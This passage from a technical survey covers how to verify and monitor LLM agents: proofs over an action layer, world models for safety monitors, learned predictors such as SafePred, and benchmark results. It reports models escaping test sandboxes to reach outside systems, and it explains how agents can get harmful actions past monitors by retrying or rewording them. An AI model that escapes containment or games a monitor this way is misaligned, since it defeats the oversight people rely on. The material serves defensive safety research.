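The second call breaks the simulation relation but loses no data. If the monitor reads m again before the deletion, it can still save the file, but if it checks only L and R after each call, it won't detect the mismatch until both copies are gone.

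Whether an undeclared effect matters depends on the property being proved and on what α keeps. The sound four-state model leaves out m and already lets delete remove either one copy or both. Turning mirroring on doesn't change the abstract state, since (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both map to (1, 1), so the simulation relation still holds. A weather tool that secretly records which cities the user asks about does not affect a proof about file copies, although it would undermine a proof about privacy.

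Descriptions that overstate what a tool can do usually cause a different problem. The model then includes behaviour that the real tool lacks. A safety proof still holds, but any plan that relies on the missing function fails, as with the restore tool and the empty trash. Descriptions that overstate a tool's restrictions are an exception. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on an exchange whose description states that the user must approve each order first, but whose code submits the order immediately. A model built from this description has no transition from "not approved" to "submitted", but the real system does.

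A builder can avoid relying on descriptions by assuming that an untrusted tool may change anything it can access, but something other than the description must then limit that access. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. Blocking network access would stop the PDF converter from uploading a document. Such limits help less in the file example, because the mirroring program would delete the remote copy even if the delete tool had no access to the server.

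### Proving what crosses the boundary

An agent can affect the world only through the software that carries out its calls, which is ordinary code that people can analyse. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove safety properties of this software rather than of the language model or the tools. They apply the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

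The agent sends the layer an action a, which consists of a type from a fixed list and its arguments. The layer, in state s, responds with a *boundary event* e, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and moves to a state s′. If the layer rejects the action, e has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable.

The proof uses an abstract specification of the layer and a detailed model of how it operates, and has to establish three things:

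- The specification meets its own policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- A simulation relation links the detailed model to the specification, and matching steps have the same action and corresponding events.
- If a step of the specification is acceptable, so is the matching step of the detailed model.

Every step of the detailed model is then acceptable, by the same induction as in the transfer theorem. The main difference is that the property covers whole steps, including the events they cause, not only the states they reach. Dafny checks the proof and translates the verified program into Python.

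Moon and Varshney enforce three rules for PocketFlow. The agent may read only files inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and may take only a limited number of steps. The method can enforce any rule that depends on the actions and their arguments, the events, and the state that the layer records. It could limit payments or network destinations, or block outgoing messages once the agent has read private data. In the file example, it could refuse to delete a local copy until a check has found the remote one, a rule that earlier proofs had to assume the agent would obey.

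Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Across four runs on two small agents, Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. But such a proof can succeed for the wrong reason, as happened with the second agent. This agent retrieves documents and answers questions from them, and the standard template for the safety property had no variables for those actions. When the language model could read the agent's code while writing the property, it left the relevant part of the template unused. The rule then applied to a record that was always empty, so it was always true, and three automatic quality checks missed this. When the language model could not read the code, it used the template's variable as a stand-in for the missing one, and the rule still constrained the agent. Two agents are too few to show how common the problem is, but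 a missing variable can clearly make a property easier to prove by making it trivial.

### An agent that may emit anything

The Dafny program represents the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted types. This over-approximation of the agent is unusually secure because the layer accepts no other actions from the agent. Unlike ProbGuard's learned chain, Moon and Varshney's guarantee still holds when the language model or prompt changes. It also holds if an attacker takes control of the agent through malicious text, or if the agent is trying to cause harm.

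The drawback is that the proof cannot use facts that hold only because the agent behaves sensibly. If the agent may emit anything, it may call delete when the only copy is on the laptop, so the layer has to block that call even for an agent that would never make it. The model also contains no probabilities, so it cannot support a claim such as "the agent deletes the wrong file in fewer than 1% of runs". It cannot support a claim that the agent will finish a task either, because the agent may send only rejected actions for ever.

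Moon and Varshney also exclude properties that depend on what the agent's words mean, such as whether a statement is true or manipulative. For an email, the layer can check the recipient and search the text for a known password, but it can't check whether the message misleads its reader.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of them is "run this shell command", the agent can use it for any deletion or network request. To judge such an action, the policy would have to predict the effects of an arbitrary program from its text. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee fails with a general command like this.

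The theorem covers events inside the layer. Extending it to the outside world relies on the assumption of *effect exclusivity*, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the layer's actions and appears in the model as an event. This assumption fails if the agent finds another route to the network or if an approved tool does more than its event represents. If the PDF converter is on the approved list, the agent can call it without breaking PocketFlow's rules, and the converter then uploads the document. The proof about the layer remains correct but does not cover the upload.

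A builder can safely let the agent do anything because the list of action types limits what it can request. But no similar list limits what a tool does once the layer has called it, so the builder still has to check or confine every approved tool.

### Whether anyone can certify that the model is complete

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that high-risk AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model. They say the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them.

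"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 uses a learned black-box simulator. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. At level 4, the model is a proven sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. PocketFlow's rule about reading files comes close to level 5, since it limits what the layer emits regardless of what happens outside. A claim that the user's file survives cannot reach that level, because in some possible worlds a fire destroys the server that holds it.

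The clearest progress has been in writing proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues identified the labour of producing specifications, models and proofs as a bottleneck. Moon and Varshney present their method as an answer to this bottleneck, and language models did that work for one small framework. Producing a trustworthy world model is a separate problem. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that nobody can, in general, certify a world model of an open and changing system as complete.

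They argue that reasoning inside the model cannot establish that it is complete, because completeness is a claim about what the model leaves out. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger one. Real-world tests cover only the conditions that arise during the tests, and some conditions, such as large outages, are too costly or dangerous to try. A model that is adequate today may also fail after a software update.

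A model can nevertheless include every outcome without including every cause. Suppose a file model allows any of its four states to follow any other, whether or not the agent acts. It then covers mirroring, links between folders, clean-up programs and the theft of the laptop, even if nobody thought of these in advance. But it proves nothing, because it allows the file to vanish even while the agent is idle. To support a meaningful guarantee, a model must rule out some outcomes, and each exclusion is a claim about the world. For example, the proof that an agent never loses the file if it only uploads assumes that upload never leads to (0, 0). That assumption would be false if the tool moved the file instead of copying it and then lost its connection.

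Krentsel and colleagues are therefore right about any model of an open system that is precise enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this argument and reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is an advantage. The faulty file model omits mirroring, but it lists (0, 1) as the only result of delete from (1, 1), so a reader who has never heard of mirroring can still ask whether (0, 0) is really impossible.

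They also suggest including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee, by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The guarantee then weakens as the plan gets longer, as it does with errors in transition probabilities. But ε is hard to set, because a builder who does not know that a behaviour exists has little basis for estimating how often it will occur.

An AI system's ability to carry out complicated plans reliably does not show that its environment is predictable enough for a safety monitor to model. The system needs to know only one course of action that works, while the monitor's model must include every effect that matters. An agent could reliably free disk space on thousands of laptops while knowing nothing about mirroring. Reliable planning is better evidence when the AI system plans harm deliberately, because it must then be able to predict that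 harm. Even so, the people building the monitor may not have the same knowledge.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that a model can be complete in a bounded domain. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where the only requirement is that the output equals the sum modulo 256. A model that lists all 65,536 input pairs and fixes the rules of Boolean logic is complete for that property, though not for timing, heat or power consumption.

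This concession supports the reply that a narrow boundary needs only a narrow model. A layer that accepts four types of action is much more like the adder than the internet, and Moon and Varshney don't need to model the internet to prove what the layer emits. The open-ended part of the problem remains, but much of it moves into effect exclusivity. This helps because engineers can test and defend one boundary more easily than they can list everything that might happen beyond it.

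Moon and Varshney add that their guarantee does not weaken as AI systems become more capable, because it depends on the correctness of ordinary software. That holds for actions sent through the layer but is less convincing for effect exclusivity, since a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the layer. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking skills, exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached real organisations' systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment, so getting out took no special skill. The theorem assumes that no such route exists, and these incidents show why engineers have to test that assumption.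 Krentsel and colleagues recommend checking the isolation before an evaluation begins and blocking all network connections except those explicitly allowed.

For the file example, a builder could give the agent a delete tool that works only in one folder outside the mirrored area, and run the tool under an account with no access to anything else. The model then has to include the account's permissions and the list of mirrored folders, but not how every synchronisation program works. But deleting a file leaves the remote copy intact only if nobody adds the folder to the mirrored area, so the monitor should read that list before each call and block changes to it until the deletion finishes.

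## Neural networks and language models as the monitor's world model

Nobody can write an accurate contract for every program, website and cloud service that an agent might use, so builders often turn to learned models. A neural network can learn the effects of actions from experience, and a language model can often predict them from its general knowledge. A language model predicting the effects of deleting a file may well mention mirroring, which the builder of the four-state model forgot. Such a warning is useful whatever its source, but it is harder to tell when a monitor can rely on a learned model's prediction that nothing will go wrong.

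### Latent models with a bound on their errors

Some learned models come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with an agent that has already learned to act in an environment whose rules nobody has written down. They train a network called an encoder, which serves as the abstraction function α, to map every real state to one of finitely many *latent states*. Other networks learn to predict the next latent state after each action and to imitate the agent using only the latent state. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the *distilled policy*. A program can then exhaustively check this policy on the latent model.

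The guarantee depends on the *local loss*, L. For a real state s and an action a, α maps the distribution of possible next states to a distribution over latent states, and the latent model predicts another distribution from α(s) and a. L is the total variation distance between these two distributions, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment.

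A *bisimulation distance* makes bisimulation a matter of degree. It is the largest difference between two states in the value of any property from a broad family, which includes the chance of reaching a violation. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. The properties are discounted, so an event t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. For properties that depend only on labels, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average distance between a real state and its latent state is at most

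γL / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this bound is 99L, because small errors build up over many steps, as in the horizon bound for Markov models. If L is 0.001, the latent model's discounted probability of a violation is wrong by at most 9.9 percentage points on average.

The label condition for transferring a proof holds by construction, because the encoder copies each state's labels into its latent state. The step condition may not hold, because a real step can be missing from the model and add little to L if it rarely occurs.

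Suppose an agent handles a long series of files on a laptop with mirroring on, and deletes an uploaded file in one step out of 1,000. The model predicts every step correctly except these deletions, where it predicts that the remote copy will survive. L is 0.001 and the average error is at most 0.099, although the model is completely wrong about the only action that can lose a file. If the agent starts deleting uploaded files in one step out of ten, L rises to 0.1 and the bound to 9.9. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound no longer gives any information, even though only the agent's behavior has changed.

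A similar bound limits how much two real states with the same latent state can differ. It multiplies γL / (1 − γ) by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of time that the distilled policy spends in the two states. If the policy spends one step in 1,000 in each state, the multiplier is 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare situations, which are often the ones a safety monitor is meant to catch.

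*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) states that the guarantees are valid only for the distilled policy, so they don't apply if a builder verifies that policy but deploys the original agent. A new language model, a new system prompt or a monitor that blocks some actions can change how often each state occurs, and the builder would then have to measure L again.

The 2023 method also fixes training problems in the earlier version, which minimised a substitute for the local loss and had an encoder that could collapse, sending almost every real state to the same one or two latent states. The new version minimises the loss directly, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. It produced distilled policies up to ten times faster than the earlier version.

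Delgrange and colleagues tested it on five standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, with latent models of 512 to 16,384 states. Their measured upper limits on L ranged from 0.13 for the spacecraft to 0.65 for a two-link pendulum. With γ = 0.99, these limits give error bounds of 13 to 64. For the cart, the discounted probability of failure in the latent model is 3.2%, with a guaranteed margin of error of about 40. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this guarantee isn't useful.

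The models may be much better than these bounds suggest, because the procedure for estimating L can overestimate it. The procedure averages 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the state that came next, so a perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.5 although its true loss is zero. A smaller γ lowers the bound. With γ = 0.5, the spacecraft's bound falls to 0.13, but a crash ten steps ahead then counts only 0.1% as much as an immediate one.

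Estimating L precisely enough also takes a lot of data. Under the formula in the 2021 paper, estimating L to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 22,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in L changes the bound by 0.99, so L has to be accurate to about 0.001, which takes around two million steps.

A builder can also use control theory to compute a guardrail in a latent space. For each latent state, a network estimates how far the system would stay from a violation if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on. The guardrail replaces any action that would make this margin too small. This is the same idea as a shield's winning region, except that a network estimates the region rather than an algorithm computing it exactly. Besides refusing actions, the guardrail can suggest a way back to safety. But the earlier proof applies only if the latent model includes every real result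 of a permitted action and the network never overestimates the margin. Training can provide evidence for both conditions but proves neither. A model with a low average loss can still miss a transition that takes the system out of the winning region.

### SafePred: a language model that predicts in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a monitor whose world model is a language model that describes consequences in ordinary language. The monitor watches agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version later break. A monitor that judges only the present situation would probably approve the change.

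SafePred works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules, merges duplicates and adds a general rule against drifting from the user's goal.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model receives a text description of the screen, the action, the task, the rules, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It predicts what will change on the screen immediately. It also predicts the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo, without simulating the steps in between.
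4. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise, the world model explains the risk, the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, and the check runs again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks with an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or meet malicious instructions, and WASP contains malicious instructions on websites. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a monitor that judges actions without predicting their later effects.

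| Monitor | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are large improvements, and SafePred did not achieve them by stopping the agent. But a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, so the scores depend partly on that judge.

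The evidence that predicting *delayed* harm helped is much weaker. The percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks. The agent followed the rules on 41 of these without a monitor and on all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them on all 44 with a general safety instruction in its prompt, but then finished only one task. Chen and colleagues give SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, but this appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the short-term successes leaves 11 out of 44, or 25%. With SafePred's long-term prediction removed, the agent followed the rules on 41 tasks and finished 10, so the prediction accounts for three fewer violations and one more finished task.

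Chen and colleagues also had several monitors label individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This one-point difference in judging steps can hardly explain the 21-point difference in finished tasks. The advice SafePred gives after a rejection probably matters more.

None of the conditions for transferring a safety proof is guaranteed by construction. The screen description may omit the mirroring setting, so two computers with identical descriptions may respond differently to the same deletion. The world model generates one account of the future, which need not cover every possible result. The risk score is not a probability with a known error, so a low score does not support claims such as "the chance of losing the file is below 1%".

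### How accurately language models predict the next state

Even without a guarantee, a monitor could rely on a model that was almost always right. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models predict the next state exactly in five text-based environments. They compared existing models with smaller ones they trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

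Li and colleagues also tested longer plans. An agent carried out a task entirely inside the trained model, which supplied every observation, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after three examples, the accuracy of a trained 7-billion-parameter model, and average success rates for seven agents using that trained model. All figures are percentages.

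| Environment | Accuracy: Claude | Accuracy: trained model | Success: real environment | Success: inside the model | Success: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0 | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1 | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1 | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7 | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
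| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0 | 48.9 | – | – | – |

Training greatly affects how well a model predicts, and simple environments with fixed rules are much easier to predict than websites and tools. The TextWorld scores are somewhat too low because a state can have more than one correct description.

The replays show that many prediction errors do not affect a plan. If errors were independent, a 30-step run at 98.6% accuracy would have a 66% chance of containing no error, yet plans made inside the SciWorld model succeeded about 90% as often as plans made in the real environment. Some plans, however, worked only in the model. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the model but only 69% on replay. In WebShop, the main difficulty was predicting search results. GPT-4o's plans succeeded on replay 56% as often as those it made in the real environment, and starting the simulation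 from real search results raised this to nearly 100%.

The agent's behaviour also affected accuracy, as the latent-model bound would suggest. After training on 4,000 SciWorld runs by GPT-4o, the model was unreliable for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's plans succeeded on replay only 49% as often as in the real environment. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised that ratio to 81%.

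Successful replays, like reliable planning in general, are weak evidence that a model includes the side effects that matter for safety. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether it does. It evaluates seven language models on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. For each call, the language model received the complete current state and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the new state.

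The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but they got the whole new state right only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed something. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% for calls with one change and at most 4% for calls with five. Many predictions for calls with five or more changes contained no change.

This scoring is stricter than a safety monitor would need. One wrong field makes the whole prediction count as wrong, and nobody can predict some fields, such as a timestamp that the tool reads from the clock. The models also ran without their reasoning modes, and newer models may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that the models regularly missed side effects of the main action, the type of error that causes the file loss in the example.

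A model can make such an error and still predict the reply correctly. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models predicted the reply perfectly in between 50% and 64% of their wrong predictions. For example, a delete tool may reply "File deleted" whether or not mirroring removes the remote copy. A conformance check therefore has to read the state as well as the reply.

A model can also have high overall accuracy but predict changes poorly. If 90% of an agent's calls change nothing, a model that is right about all of those calls but only 20% of the others is 92% accurate.

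Prediction is even harder when other people and programs are also acting. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders secretly and carry them out at the same time. A model trained on game records predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% with only one player's. In the phases when armies move, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. Assuming that the other players would do nothing gave about the same result, 1.9%. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

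An agent working in a shared folder has a similar problem, because colleagues and synchronisation programs may act at the same time. A sound model allows for anything they might do, but a language model that writes a single prediction covers only one possible outcome, which may be wrong.

### Advice, enforced verdicts and corrupted predictions

A November 2026 study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separates the effect of a prediction from the effect of the machinery around it. They compared three arrangements:

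- With *no prediction*, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- With *advisory* prediction, the agent may consult a world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
- With *enforced* prediction, the monitor checks every eligible action, blocks those it predicts to be too risky and asks the agent for a revision, which it checks again.

The environment's own permissions still applied in all three arrangements. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model. One environment, HarnessAudit, contains office-type tasks with limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, and its completion score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

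| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

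Enforced prediction improved the safety score for all four agents, by between 3 and 10 points. Advisory prediction improved it for two agents and lowered it for the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Qwen's score without prediction varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across the study's comparisons, so a two-point change is weak evidence of an effect.

In IS-Bench, a simulation of household tasks, the results were less favourable. Enforced prediction raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's from 28.3% to 21.2%. The other two models' shares changed by less than two percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra's results with advisory prediction show roughly how much these shares vary by chance. It never consulted the world model, yet it completed 22.0% of tasks safely, compared with 27.5% when no world model was available.

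Enforcement raised the average number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task and from about 45,000 to 141,000 per household task.

The world model's advice often changed what the agents did without making it safer. The agents consulted the model in 25% to 47% of the office runs, and changed the proposed action after about nine in ten consultations. But at most 20% of the recorded responses turned an unsafe action into a safe one, and for GPT-5.6 Terra none did. A favourable prediction could also reassure an agent. In one run, the agent prepared a compliance report, consulted the world model, received a risk score of zero and submitted the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

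Zhao and colleagues tested whether the predictions themselves were reliable, using seven models on recorded runs to predict up to six actions ahead for office work and three for household tasks. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. If only 5% of actions are risky, a model that never predicts a risk is 95% accurate but misses every risky action. But one model's detection rate stayed comparatively steady, and some household scores recovered at later steps.

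This test requires a model to predict both the environment and the agent, because a risk five actions ahead depends on what the agent does in between. Some of the missed risks may therefore come from the agent being hard to predict rather than from errors about the environment. A monitor that has to ensure safety whatever the agent does avoids predicting the agent by considering every possible next action, as a shield does.

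Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions in the enforced arrangement. They removed the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. In other tests, they reversed the prediction, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky, or replaced it with the observed result of running the action in a sandbox (a separate copy of the environment). The table shows some of the results for Qwen.

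| What the monitor used | Verdict on each action | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | From the observed result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues rightly conclude that a better safety score does not show that an agent made faithful use of a prediction. However, four of the five corruptions left the predicted verdict in place, so the monitor could still block actions using the original prediction. The Qwen results with unrelated text show that blocking can work without a useful explanation, but not that the verdicts were worthless. The agent finishes less of its work without one.

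Reversing the predictions corrupted the monitor's verdicts but raised the safety score. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed monitor presumably blocks most of them, and the agent seldom gets far enough to do damage. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

The sandbox showed the real immediate effect of each action, but violations remained. Qwen and GLM were about as safe as with ordinary predictions. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score rose slightly, so accurate predictions can help some agents considerably. But accurately predicting one step does not rule out harm several steps later, as in the water tank. A sandbox is also a simplified model. If it contains a copy of the file but not the mirroring program, the deletion will look harmless there.

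### Why a better safety score does not establish a trustworthy model

A safety score measures the combined effect of the agent, the monitor and the monitor's feedback. The score can improve because the monitor predicts harm well, because its feedback makes the agent more careful, or because the agent does less. Only accurate prediction of harm makes the monitor's verdict on an individual action trustworthy.

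Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would cause harm. One monitor blocks half of all actions at random. Another blocks 15 of the harmful actions and 30 of the harmless ones.

| Monitor | Harmful actions permitted | All actions permitted | Share of permitted actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Blocks at random | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Predicts harm | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |

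The random monitor halves the number of harmful actions, which would look like a clear improvement in a safety score. But an action it permits is exactly as likely to cause harm as it was without the monitor, so the monitor's approval is no evidence that the action is safe. The predictive monitor's approval is informative, although a user with an irreplaceable file might not accept a 0.5% chance of harm.

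A builder therefore has to measure how often permitted actions turn out to be harmful, with a separate measurement for irreversible actions. It is also useful to compare the monitor with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. If their safety scores are similar, the monitor's predictions contribute little. Zhao and colleagues' reversed predictions serve a similar purpose, and the problem is immediately visible in the completion score.

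These measurements still describe the actions the agent proposed during the test. Its proposals may change once it receives the verdicts and responds to them.

### Selecting the actions that the model overrates

An agent that compares many plans and picks the one its world model rates highest tends to pick a plan that the model overrates. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single plan's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate averages about 56% among two plans, 65% among ten, and 75% among a hundred. Comparing more plans therefore raises the predicted chance of success while the real chance stays at 50%.

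Choosing the plan the model rates highest can still help if some plans really are better than others. But the model tends to overestimate the plan it chooses, and by more when there are more plans or the model's errors are larger. Similarly, the action with the lowest predicted risk is often one whose risk the model underestimates.

Ni and colleagues found that language models overestimated how often plans would succeed in Diplomacy. The models were also less useful for choosing between actions when they had no information about what the other players would do. A plan may then look good only because the model has wrongly predicted their responses.

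In WebShop, Li and colleagues tested whether a world model could prevent mistaken purchases, which end the task and cannot be undone. Before buying, the agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the model predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping, up to a maximum number of checks. Checking helped all seven agents, but four did worse with a limit of 50 checks than with a limit of 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 25.0% of tasks without checks, 31.0% with a limit of 2 and 27.5% with a limit of 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lead the agent into situations unlike those in the model's training data. The decline could also occur because more checks give the agent more chances to find a purchase that the model overrates. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

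An agent that revises a blocked action until it passes is also selecting for the model's errors, even though it considers candidates one at a time. This can happen without any intent to evade the monitor, simply because the agent keeps trying to finish the task.

Suppose the monitor approves 5% of harmful actions, and the agent proposes ten versions of a harmful action. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the errors have a common cause, such as a screen description that omits mirroring, further attempts may add little risk, but the first version may already pass. An agent that learns from rejections which wording the monitor accepts could raise the chance above 40%.

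The danger is greatest when there is no safe way to finish the task, as when an agent with only the upload and delete tools has to free disk space on a laptop with mirroring on. If a plan that finishes the task passes the monitor, the monitor has misjudged it. Repeating the check until a plan passes therefore discards the monitor's correct rejections until it wrongly approves a plan.

One of Zhao and colleagues' household runs shows how this can happen. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and advised switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could use. The agent then proposed pouring again, and this time the world model gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the monitor permitted it. The strip was still live, and the run failed its safety check.

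A sound shield does not have this weakness, because it blocks every unsafe action while its model's assumptions hold. If a monitor is sometimes wrong, its builder has to limit the total risk across all attempts. To keep the chance of approving any harmful version to at most 5% over ten attempts, the error rate on each attempt must be at most 0.5%, because in the worst case the ten probabilities add up.

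The monitor can also store its reason for blocking an action. In the power-strip example, it could have recorded "the strip is live" and blocked pouring until an observation showed that the strip was no longer live. New wording, a new plan or a failed attempt to fix the problem would not lift the block. For the file, the monitor could block every action that removes the local copy until it has confirmed that mirroring is off or that a protected backup exists. If the agent cannot get that evidence within a few attempts, it should stop and tell the user that it has found no safe way to free the space.
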